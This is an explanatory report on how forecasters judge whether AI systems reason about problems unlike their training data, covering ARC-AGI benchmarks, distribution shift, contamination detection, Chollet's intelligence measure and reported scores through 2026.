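# Forecasting whether large AI systems can reason about problems unlike their training data

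## Training data, unseen problems and benchmarks

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous body of writing and then on practice tasks. When it answers a question correctly, it may have worked the answer out, or its training may have included something very similar. Forecasters need to know which, because recall won't carry over to problems that nobody has yet written down, whereas reasoning should. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to tell the two apart. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, has since added ARC-AGI-2 (2025) and ARC-AGI-3 (2026). Forecasters use scores on these tests as evidence of how far AI systems will generalise.

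### How developers train a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two main stages of training in detail. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet, and predicts how each one continues. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not been trained specifically to solve problems.

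Models get practice at solving problems during post-training, and the most relevant part here is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a maths problem or writes some code, a program checks the result, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to correct results more likely. The research group Epoch AI dates the current wave of this training to OpenAI's model o1, which was trained on maths and coding problems; laboratories have since widened the range of tasks. A model's training distribution is the range of problems and texts from which developers draw all these examples, together with how often each kind occurs.

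A model with this second kind of training, a reasoning model, writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once chose a sugar cube and then interpreted each line to fit. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The extra computation a model uses on a problem after receiving it is called test-time compute, and since early 2025 it has driven a growing share of the improvement in AI systems. A chain of thought does not prove original reasoning, because the model learned to write such chains from practice problems, and the steps may resemble its training data as closely as the answer does.

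### Three grades of unfamiliarity

If the training text contains the sum 123 + 10 with its answer, 133, a model can answer it from memory. This is an exact repeat. The sum 71,123 + 48,610 may well have never appeared anywhere, but it follows rules that the training text illustrates many times, so it is a new problem of a familiar kind. A problem of an unfamiliar kind might change the plus sign to mean "add the two numbers, then add 5 more", so that 123 + 10 makes 138, and give the test-taker a few solved examples without stating the rule. Researchers call such a problem out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs in kind from what the training distribution would produce. A problem like the long ordinary sum is not OOD merely because it is absent from the training set.

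*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such altered sums, with nine types of alteration. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 19.8% when it had neither the rule nor any examples. Almost all of that score came from the roughly one-fifth of questions where the ordinary answer is also right under the altered rule (if plus and times change places, 2 + 2 still makes 4). When O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, no model without examples scored above 0.4%. GPT-5 reached 73.7% with 8 solved examples and 87.7% with 512, so it did find unfamiliar rules most of the time when it had enough examples. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model without GPT-5's long reasoning, reached only 51.3% with the same 512 examples.

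A few examples can fit more than one rule. The single example 123 + 10 = 138 fits the rule "add 5 more", but it also fits "count the second number one and a half times". A further example, 40 + 2 = 47, rules out the second rule, which would give 43. O'Brien and colleagues checked how often models had settled on a different rule from the intended one that still fit every example they were shown. Counting those answers as correct raised GPT-5's score by 59 percentage points when it had one example, but by almost nothing when it had 16 or more. A model can therefore reason soundly and still get an unfamiliar problem wrong because it had too little evidence.

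The borders between the grades are not sharp. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out that examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's success on such an exam would not predict its success with larger numbers, even though the rules of addition are the same. A problem's grade also depends on who is solving it. If a developer trains a model on thousands of sums that secretly add an extra 5, 123 + 10 = 138 becomes a familiar kind of problem for that model but stays unfamiliar to others. Such training may not help much with other alterations. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a small model on eight of their alterations and tested it on the ninth, it mostly gained little or got worse. The one clear exception was a rule that put a minus sign in front of the result.

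### A grid puzzle, and why tests keep tasks secret

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which each task consists of a few pairs of input and output grids, usually about three, and one or more test inputs. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten values, which human solvers see as colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and use it to produce the whole output grid for each test input, with two attempts allowed.

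Here is a small puzzle in that style, on a black five-by-five grid. In the first pair, the input has a red square of four cells in the top left corner and a single green cell in the bottom right corner. The output has only the square, in the same place but now green. In the second pair, the input has a blue bar of three cells at the right end of the bottom row and a single yellow cell in the top left corner. The output has only the bar, now yellow. The test input has a grey L of four cells in the middle and a single orange cell in the top right corner.

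Most people will say that the larger shape takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears. The answer is then an orange L in the middle of an otherwise black grid. The first pair also fits another rule, that the shape on the left takes the colour of the shape on the right. The second pair rules this out, much as 40 + 2 = 47 ruled out the rival reading of the altered sum. Solving the puzzle requires the idea that touching cells of one colour form an object, and that one object can be bigger than another, but it doesn't require language or facts about the world. Chollet and colleagues confine ARC tasks to such Core Knowledge, the basic notions of objects, counting and simple geometry that children typically acquire before the age of four.

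If this puzzle and its solution were on the internet before a model's training, a correct orange L would say little about rule-finding. Secrecy is the ordinary defence, and it has a statistical rationale that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, lay out. Let *f* be a model, *x*ᵢ the questions on a test of *n* items, *y*ᵢ the right answers, and ℓ a measure of error, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's average error on the test is

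$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

A model's average error on test items is a fair estimate of its error on fresh questions if the items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from the same source, and are numerous enough. If the model was trained on the test items, they are no longer independent of it. Its score then partly measures memory, and the estimated error is too low.

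The ARC Prize Foundation divides its tasks by who may see them. Anyone may study the public tasks or train on them. During official testing, the foundation sends the semi-private tasks, of which ARC-AGI-2 has 120, to commercial models over the internet. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but the foundation acknowledges that some may still leak over time. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have been exposed too. Another 120 tasks form the private set, which the foundation never gives to third parties and uses to decide the final ranking in its competition.

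Keeping test problems secret protects only against exact repeats. A hidden puzzle about recolouring shapes is still a familiar kind of problem to a model that has practised on many published ones, and the ARC Prize Foundation itself describes the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 as sharing their structure and underlying concepts with the public ones. Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that models were benefiting from this resemblance on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or by design, though they could not tell by how much. The statistical guarantee does not extend to other kinds of question either, because it covers only further questions from the same source.

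### Why forecasters care

Chollet and colleagues also proposed a rule for what the AI systems of 2025 could reliably automate: tasks where the training text covers the necessary knowledge and some signal shows whether an attempt has succeeded. If that rule continued to hold, automation would spread field by field, as fast as somebody pays to collect the knowledge and build the checkers, and people would keep doing the work that lacked data. A system that could handle unfamiliar kinds of problems would not be limited in this way. It could do research, including research on better AI, which is why forecasts of very rapid progress often depend on this ability.

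In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in the autumn of 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* had still listed maths problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do.

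Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, and the argument does not depend on systems mastering every kind of unfamiliar problem. In Patel's account, much of AI research consists of well-defined questions with measurable results, where persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a great deal. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. The two positions are compatible, but they differ on how much of research consists of asking new questions, and a puzzle score cannot settle that. Ordinary jobs may be a harder case than mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less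 useful at work.

Forecasters who follow the same news still predict very different dates. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Neither considers that a huge difference, yet Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

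### From a score to a forecast

A forecaster who starts from an ARC score infers that the score measures reasoning on new problems, that the result also applies to problems outside the test, and that the trend will continue.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* overstates what a score shows when it says that testing a system on tasks it has never met "ensures" that it is reasoning in general and not memorising. The tasks may have leaked or may resemble ones the system has practised, and some answers may be right by coincidence, as a fifth of the altered sums were. The score can also change with the software around the model, which controls what the model can remember and use, and it can be too low if the model has trouble with the required answer format. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers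 often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, although leaked items and errors in the answer key distort the results.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) raises a deeper difficulty, taken from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the description "green", but it also fits "green if examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue", so those emeralds are no evidence for one description over the other. A high ARC score likewise fits "reasons about new problems", "solves grid puzzles" and "solves grid puzzles that resemble the published ones". Distinguishing between these descriptions requires problems on which they predict different results, rather than more puzzles of the same design.

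Conclusions drawn from a benchmark don't extend beyond it if conditions elsewhere differ in a way that matters. A research problem, for example, may lack both the worked examples and the single correct answer that an ARC puzzle has. The system may differ too, since testers often examine the model alone, while companies sell products that add search and other tools. Reynolds cites legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of fabricated material because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found fabrications on more than 17% of queries.

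Benchmark scores cannot pass 100%, so a trend stops being informative to forecasters as the best systems approach that limit, and a harder successor test starts a separate series. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, leading AI systems scored 0.26%. Developers also target prominent benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues warn that developers' methods gradually become suited to the particular test, so rising scores may partly reflect effort spent on that test. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) asserts that the earlier versions "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs. Because the foundation makes the tests, this claim needs checking against forecasts recorded in advance.

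Reynolds's central point is that evidence for each of two inferences supports the two in sequence only if the conclusion of the first is the starting point of the second. Suppose one team shows that a model on its own can find the rules of unfamiliar grid puzzles, and another shows that a product with search tools and human reviewers does useful laboratory work. Both findings could be correct, but the puzzle score would still be no evidence about laboratory work, because the second team studied a different system under different conditions and its finding did not depend on the score.

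## Measuring how new a problem is to a model

Whether a problem is new to a model depends on what the model has already practised. Statistical methods can compare the problem with that material exactly, but only with knowledge of the training data. In 2019 Chollet proposed another method, which requires the lengths of the shortest possible programs. Outsiders have neither the data nor these lengths for a large commercial model, so they mostly use rougher measures, which can wrongly class a problem as new or familiar.

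### When test data differ from training data

Treat each example as a pair: an input *x*, such as a question, and the right output *y*. A distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the frequency of every pair, and it splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The probability *p*(*x*, *y*) of seeing input *x* with output *y* is the product of two factors. The first, *p*(*x*), is how often the input occurs, and the second, *p*(*y*|*x*), is how likely the output is to be the right one for that input. A distribution shift occurs when *p*(*x*, *y*) differs between the training and test data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems, sorts shifts by which factor changes.

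In a covariate shift, only the inputs change. Suppose a developer trains a model to classify reviews of phones and laptops as favourable or unfavourable, then tests it on reviews of a newly released product. The vocabulary is new, but the criteria for a favourable review are the same. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same and the right answers change. The review paper's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review.

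O'Brien and colleagues' altered sums are a label shift if the model is given only the sum, because 123 + 10 now has a different right answer. If solved examples come before the sum, the input is different, so the old and new answers no longer conflict. According to the review, adding an indicator like this turns a label shift into a covariate shift. Every ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, so even one with a very strange rule can count formally as only a change of inputs, which makes the formal category a poor guide to how hard the change is to handle.

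In a compositional shift, every element of the test appears in training, but some combinations are new. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of birds. The training set covers three of the four pairings of bird and background: water birds on water, land birds on land and land birds on water. The test adds water birds on land. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to chains of operations and requires that no chain occur in both training and test. For example, a model might train on "reverse the list, then double each number" and "double each number, then sort", and then be tested on "reverse, then sort".

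High accuracy in training doesn't show what a model will do with the missing combination. One bird classifier might use only the bird, while another might answer "water bird" only when it detects both a water bird and water. They give the same answers on all three training pairings, but the second gets the fourth, a water bird on land, wrong. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict how physical objects will move.

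The statistical definition has two weaknesses for forecasting. It describes collections of problems, but a forecaster may want to know about a single theorem or puzzle. It also counts any difference in frequency as a shift, so a test with slightly more long sums than the training data would qualify. An OOD problem has to differ from the training data in kind, not just in frequency.

### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

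*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, represents the training distribution of a large model as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{pre}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha_j P_j,$$

where each *P*ⱼ is one of *M* sources, such as computer code or encyclopaedias, and αⱼ is its share. Most leading developers publish neither the full list of sources nor the shares. Researchers then tend to take it for granted that their test differs from the training data, a practice that the 2022 review labels "assumed shift". Its example is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, several of which were meant to measure generalisation in models whose training data were secret. Even made-up words are no safeguard. Psychologists have tested children's grammar with invented words such as "wug" since 1958, and a researcher who tries this on a language model can't be sure that the model never met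 the word.

Publication would not solve the whole problem. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) argue in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that developers now train on so much text that nobody can reasonably keep benchmarks separate from it. Some researchers try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. *WildTrace* (2026) found that such methods perform poorly after post-training on a realistic scale. Evaluations of these methods can also mislead, because the texts a model did and didn't train on often differ in other ways, such as subject, and a method may be detecting that difference instead.

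### Chollet's definition of intelligence

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet released the first puzzles alongside a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Skill is how well a system currently performs a task. A developer can produce almost any level of skill by building in the solution or supplying enormous amounts of practice, so a high score alone is little evidence of how well the system learns. Chollet therefore asks how much skill a system gains given what it started with and what it has practised.

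The paper distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation is handling new cases of a known task, such as reading digits in unfamiliar handwriting. Broad generalisation is handling situations the designers did not foresee, within a wide family of tasks, as a household robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019, Chollet's only examples of systems capable of this were humans and perhaps some other animals. Chollet also distinguishes problems that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developer too. A chess program constantly meets new positions, but its programmers knew the rules and may have prepared it for those positions.

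To turn this into a formula, Chollet uses program length. Let *K*(*s*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *s*, and *K*(*s* | *r*) the length of the shortest one that may consult *r* for free. For a task *T*, let *S* be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill, θ. Three fractions then describe a learner's situation:

- Priors, *P*, are the share of *S* that the system already has at the start: *K*(*S*) − *K*(*S* | starting system), divided by *K*(*S*).
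- Experience, *E*, is the information about *S* that practice supplies beyond what the system has at each step, added up and divided by *K*(*S*).
- Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share of *S* still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material.

With some simplification, the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is

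$$I=\operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[v_T\,\theta_T\,\frac{GD_T}{P_T+E_T}\right],$$

where Avg is the average over the tasks and *v* is a weight that makes different tasks comparable. The full formula also averages over the courses of practice that could lead to the required skill.

Suppose that systems A and B both score 80% on a new game, so θ = 0.8, and set *v* to 1. The shortest program that plays this well is 100 bits long. Both systems start with 20 of those bits, which makes *P* = 0.2. Practice gives A another 20 bits and leaves 60 for it to work out, so *E* = 0.2 and *GD* = 0.6. B's much longer practice supplies 60 bits and leaves only 20, so *E* = 0.6 and *GD* = 0.2. The results are

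$$I_A=0.8\times\frac{0.6}{0.2+0.2}=1.2,\qquad I_B=0.8\times\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.6}=0.2.$$

The two systems would tie on a leaderboard, but by Chollet's measure A is six times as intelligent. B's extra practice lowers its score in two ways, by raising *E* and by leaving less to generalise. The difference matters for predicting which system will cope with the next game, but it gives a customer who only wants this game played well no reason to prefer A.

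Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because no program can calculate *K*(*s*) for every *s*. If one could, a short program could use it to search all possible strings in order and print the first one with *K* above a million bits. This is a contradiction, because a program much shorter than a million bits would print a string that needs more than a million. The length of any program that prints *s* is an upper limit on *K*(*s*). But *P*, *E* and *GD* depend on differences and ratios, and upper limits on two lengths don't limit the difference between them.

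The ARC puzzles are designed to keep the fractions similar for everyone, without calculating them. Each test-taker sees the same few examples, and the tasks require no prior knowledge beyond Core Knowledge. If a developer trains a model on many similar puzzles, *E* rises for that model, but you can't detect the increase from the score.

### Searching the training data for near matches

The substitute that is easiest to compute is text overlap. A common filter flags a training document if it shares a run of 13 words with a test item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined how much such filters miss, using Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but contain everything needed to solve it. For example, one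 test problem is to write a program that flattens a list of lists, and its official solution uses a stack. The training data contained a function that does the same job recursively, with different names and comments.

Such duplicates turned up for 76% of the programming contest problems in the CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Measuring overlap can also make a new problem look familiar. For example, the question "123 + 10" matches a familiar sum character for character even when the rule behind it has changed.

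Embeddings are meant to capture meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar matters get lists that point in similar directions. A problem's novelty is then its distance from the nearest training document:

$$N(q)=\min_{d\in C}\big(1-\cos(\phi(q),\phi(d))\big).$$

Here *q* is the problem, *C* is the collection of training documents, φ is the embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) applies this measure to text that models write, and it also works for test problems.

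Embedding similarity is a weak guide to whether a document reveals a problem's solution. Among the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, 60–85% of those with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and almost none of those at the low end were. But the nearest document was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems; for many others, a duplicate appeared further down the list. The nearest matches to a set of hard logic puzzles were mostly much easier puzzles of the same type. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on close neighbours that were not duplicates, its scores barely changed. Embeddings seem to capture a problem's topic more reliably than its method of solution, so a search based on them can miss an old method in a new setting.

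### Tracing an answer to its sources

Ruis and colleagues started from the answer and asked which training documents had made it more likely. The direct way to find out would be to remove one document, retrain the model and compare, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

$$\mathcal I(x)=-\nabla_W f(W)^{\top}\,\mathbf H^{-1}\,\nabla_W \ell(x,W).$$

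*W* is the model's weights, ℓ(*x*, *W*) is its error on document *x*, and *f*(*W*) is the log of the probability it gives the answer. The symbol ∇ marks how a quantity responds to small changes in the weights. The matrix **H** describes how the training error curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts ∇ℓ(*x*, *W*) into an estimate of how the weights would change if *x* counted more in training. A high value of 𝓘 means that counting *x* more heavily would make the answer more probable.

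The team ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents for these questions often showed a method rather than the answer. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for slopes for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

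This is good evidence that the models weren't recalling stored answers, at least for these questions, but it isn't evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problem, because the models had read how to calculate a slope and then did so with other numbers. Ruis and colleagues chose question types on which the models were already at least 80% correct. They also covered only a sample of the pre-training text and left out later training. They acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample might have mattered more, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The method needs the weights and the training documents, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial model.

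### Comparing two games by program length

The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are small games without instructions. The foundation's designers required each game to be new relative to existing video games and to the games they had already made. As a practical check, they again used program length. They judged two of their games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined.

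The check is more lenient than it looks. Let *K*_A and *K*_B be the lengths of the shortest programs for two games, and *K*_AB the length of the shortest program that solves both. The designers object to a pair if

$$K_{AB}\le\tfrac12\,(K_A+K_B).$$

A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so *K*_AB is at least as large as the larger of *K*_A and *K*_B, and therefore at least as large as their average. With the shortest programs, the condition holds only if a single program, no longer than either solution, solves both games. If each game needs 100 lines of code and 80 of those lines are common to both, the joint program has 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 lines. That is 40% shorter than the two separate programs combined, but the pair still passes as distinct. Real solution programs are rarely the shortest possible, so the check may catch some other pairs, but it mainly guards against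 near-copies.

It also compares the games only with one another, not with a model's training data. The foundation says it made the private games out-of-distribution relative to the public ones, which prevents a developer from preparing a model simply by training it on the public games. The developer could still have trained the model on other games that resemble the private ones.

### Does every test point lie outside the training data?

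All these measures assume that some problems are closer to the training data than others, and that the difference matters. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) dispute a common version of that assumption in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They use a standard geometric definition, in which a model interpolates if a new point lies within the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates otherwise. For pins on a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. An image with thousands of pixel values is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, where almost no new images fall inside the hull.

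For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point will probably lie inside the hull of the training points only if there are more than roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. Real images also fell outside the hull more often as the number of dimensions grew. When Balestriero and colleagues described ImageNet images by 10 numbers from inside a trained network, 90% of the test images fell within the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Since image classifiers work well anyway, the team concluded that they extrapolate all the time, which would make success outside the training data ordinary.

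But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so there was no distribution shift even though they lay outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that this could happen. The result therefore rules out the hull as a measure of novelty, but not the comparison of distributions. Balestriero and colleagues call for better geometric definitions. How far outside the hull a point lies may matter more than whether it lies outside. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also found that all test images were outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as limited.

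Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had measured in the wrong space. Small image classifiers worked about as well when the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer were compressed to 8 or even 4, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull of the training data. But Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make outlying points look as if they were inside, so this result doesn't show that hull membership is a good measure of novelty. More usefully, Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicted correct answers better than hull membership did. The experiments used only handwritten digits and small photographs, so the same distances may not work for a language model's reasoning.

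### Novelty relative to the solver

The dispute over the hull depended on the choice of space, and a sceptic could object more generally that no task is new in itself, so a benchmark of "novel" tasks is a confusion. In support, the sceptic could cite Alspector (2021), who proposes in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* to measure novelty by how much an agent must edit its own skill programs to cope with a change. An agent with a program for recolouring the larger of two shapes would hardly need to edit anything to solve the orange L puzzle, while one that had only ever moved shapes would need to edit a lot. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) treats the standard of comparison as a choice between a model's pre-training text, a body of human writing and the model's own output, each of which gives a different notion of what is new.

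A problem is new only relative to a particular solver, but its newness can still be measured, just as a town's distance can be measured from a given place. Chollet's fractions already include the starting system, so they give different values for different solvers. A fair objection is that the results depend on the language in which the programs are written. A standard theorem shows that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That hardly matters for a program of a billion bits. But for a grid puzzle with a solution a few hundred bits long, the translator may be longer than the solution, and which of two puzzles counts as simpler can depend on the language.

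ARC's designers in effect defined novelty relative to what people already know, taking objects, counting and simple geometry as given. Their tasks are new to an unprepared person, and the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard tries to match this by reporting only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. The tasks may still be familiar to a model that has trained on similar ones.

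## The ARC grid puzzles and the methods that solved them

For more than four years, almost nothing researchers tried on ARC-AGI-1 worked well. Between 2024 and the end of 2026, very different systems solved most of its puzzles and then most of those in its harder successor. These systems differed in how much of the answer their makers supplied in advance and how much the computer had to work out during the test.

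### How the designers built the two tests

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in November 2019 with 1,000 tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that stayed secret. People wrote every task by hand and gave each its own logic, so that nobody could prepare for a particular one. The training tasks introduce the format and all the Core Knowledge ideas that the other tasks need.

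An attempt fails if even one cell is wrong, and a grid can have up to 900 cells. A task can also have several test inputs, and the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 have 172 in total. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) explains that the final score is the share of test inputs answered correctly in each task, averaged over all tasks. A solver that gets one of a task's two inputs right therefore gets half credit for that task.

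Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to Vahdati and colleagues, and a computer can solve many of them by trying enough combinations of simple operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but has longer rules. Some tasks use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer, and others apply a rule only in certain contexts. In many, each step depends on the result of the one before. An ARC-AGI-2 version of the orange L puzzle might slide the recoloured shape towards the corner where the single cell had been, turning it whenever it hit an edge. To find the final grid, a solver would have to work through the moves in order.

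### What a human score of 100% means

Two people took the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task, so the human score for that test is given as 100%. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 members of the public. A task qualified only if at least two people solved it within two attempts, and about nine or ten people tried each one, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore comes from how the designers chose the tasks, and no individual had to achieve it.

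The average individual tester scored 60%. If each of *n* testers solves a task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of them succeed is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With nine testers and *p* = 0.6, this is 99.6%. Even if *p* were only 0.3, four tasks in five would qualify. Real tasks vary in difficulty and people vary in ability, but the calculation shows that a panel can easily score 100% even when its individual members score far lower.

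Vahdati and colleagues also report that about 75% of the people who attempted a given task solved it. The 75% is an average over tasks, while the 60% is an average over people, and the discarded tasks may account for some of the gap. Testers spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a task.

In an independent study of ARC-AGI-1, 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. About ten workers were assigned to each task, and 99% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of them. (Vahdati and colleagues give 77% for the evaluation tasks, which looks like the training figure mislabeled.) A system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 beats the average tester but falls well short of what a panel of testers can solve between them. Forecasts of when AI will reach "human level" on these puzzles need to specify whether that means the average tester or the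 panel, because the dates can be months apart.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The best-known results come from two kinds of testing. In the first, commercial models run on their makers' computers, at whatever cost the maker will pay. In the second, entrants in the annual contest on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions, work within fixed limits. In 2026 a contest system had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 hidden tasks, or three minutes a task. ARC Prize also bars internet access during scoring, so entrants can't call a commercial model, and it requires them to publish their code before they receive a private score.

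In the results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had announced that 2026 was the test's last year as an official contest, so the prize would have gone to the top score in any case.

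| Date | System | Test and tasks | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Program search (contest) | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% | contest limits |
| Late 2024 | The ARChitects (contest) | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | contest limits |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% | $4,500 |
| November 2025 | NVARC (contest) | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
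| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 96% | $7.17 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen (contest) | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | contest limits |

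OpenAI's o3 preview made the test famous by scoring 75.7% at a lower setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it partly on public ARC tasks. In April 2025, the company released a different version of o3, which scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A year after the preview, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than the preview had, for about 1/390th of the price. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of that saving to fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle.

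Chen's result may be the more surprising one for a forecaster. NVARC's 24.03% in 2025 cost $0.20 a task, and the 2026 contest had the same budget, so a full-length run in 2026 should cost about the same. Ten months before Chen's result, the best commercial score on the same benchmark was lower and cost nearly 70 times as much, though on a different set of hidden tasks.

Small differences in the table mean little. If a system's true success rate is *s* and the test has *n* tasks, the score has a standard error of roughly

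$$\sqrt{s(1-s)/n},$$

which is 3.9 percentage points for a 24% system on 120 tasks and 2.6 points for one at 91%. Chance in the program itself adds more. Nguyen and Trinh ran identical copies of one system repeatedly on the same tasks and found a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

### Searching over hand-written operations

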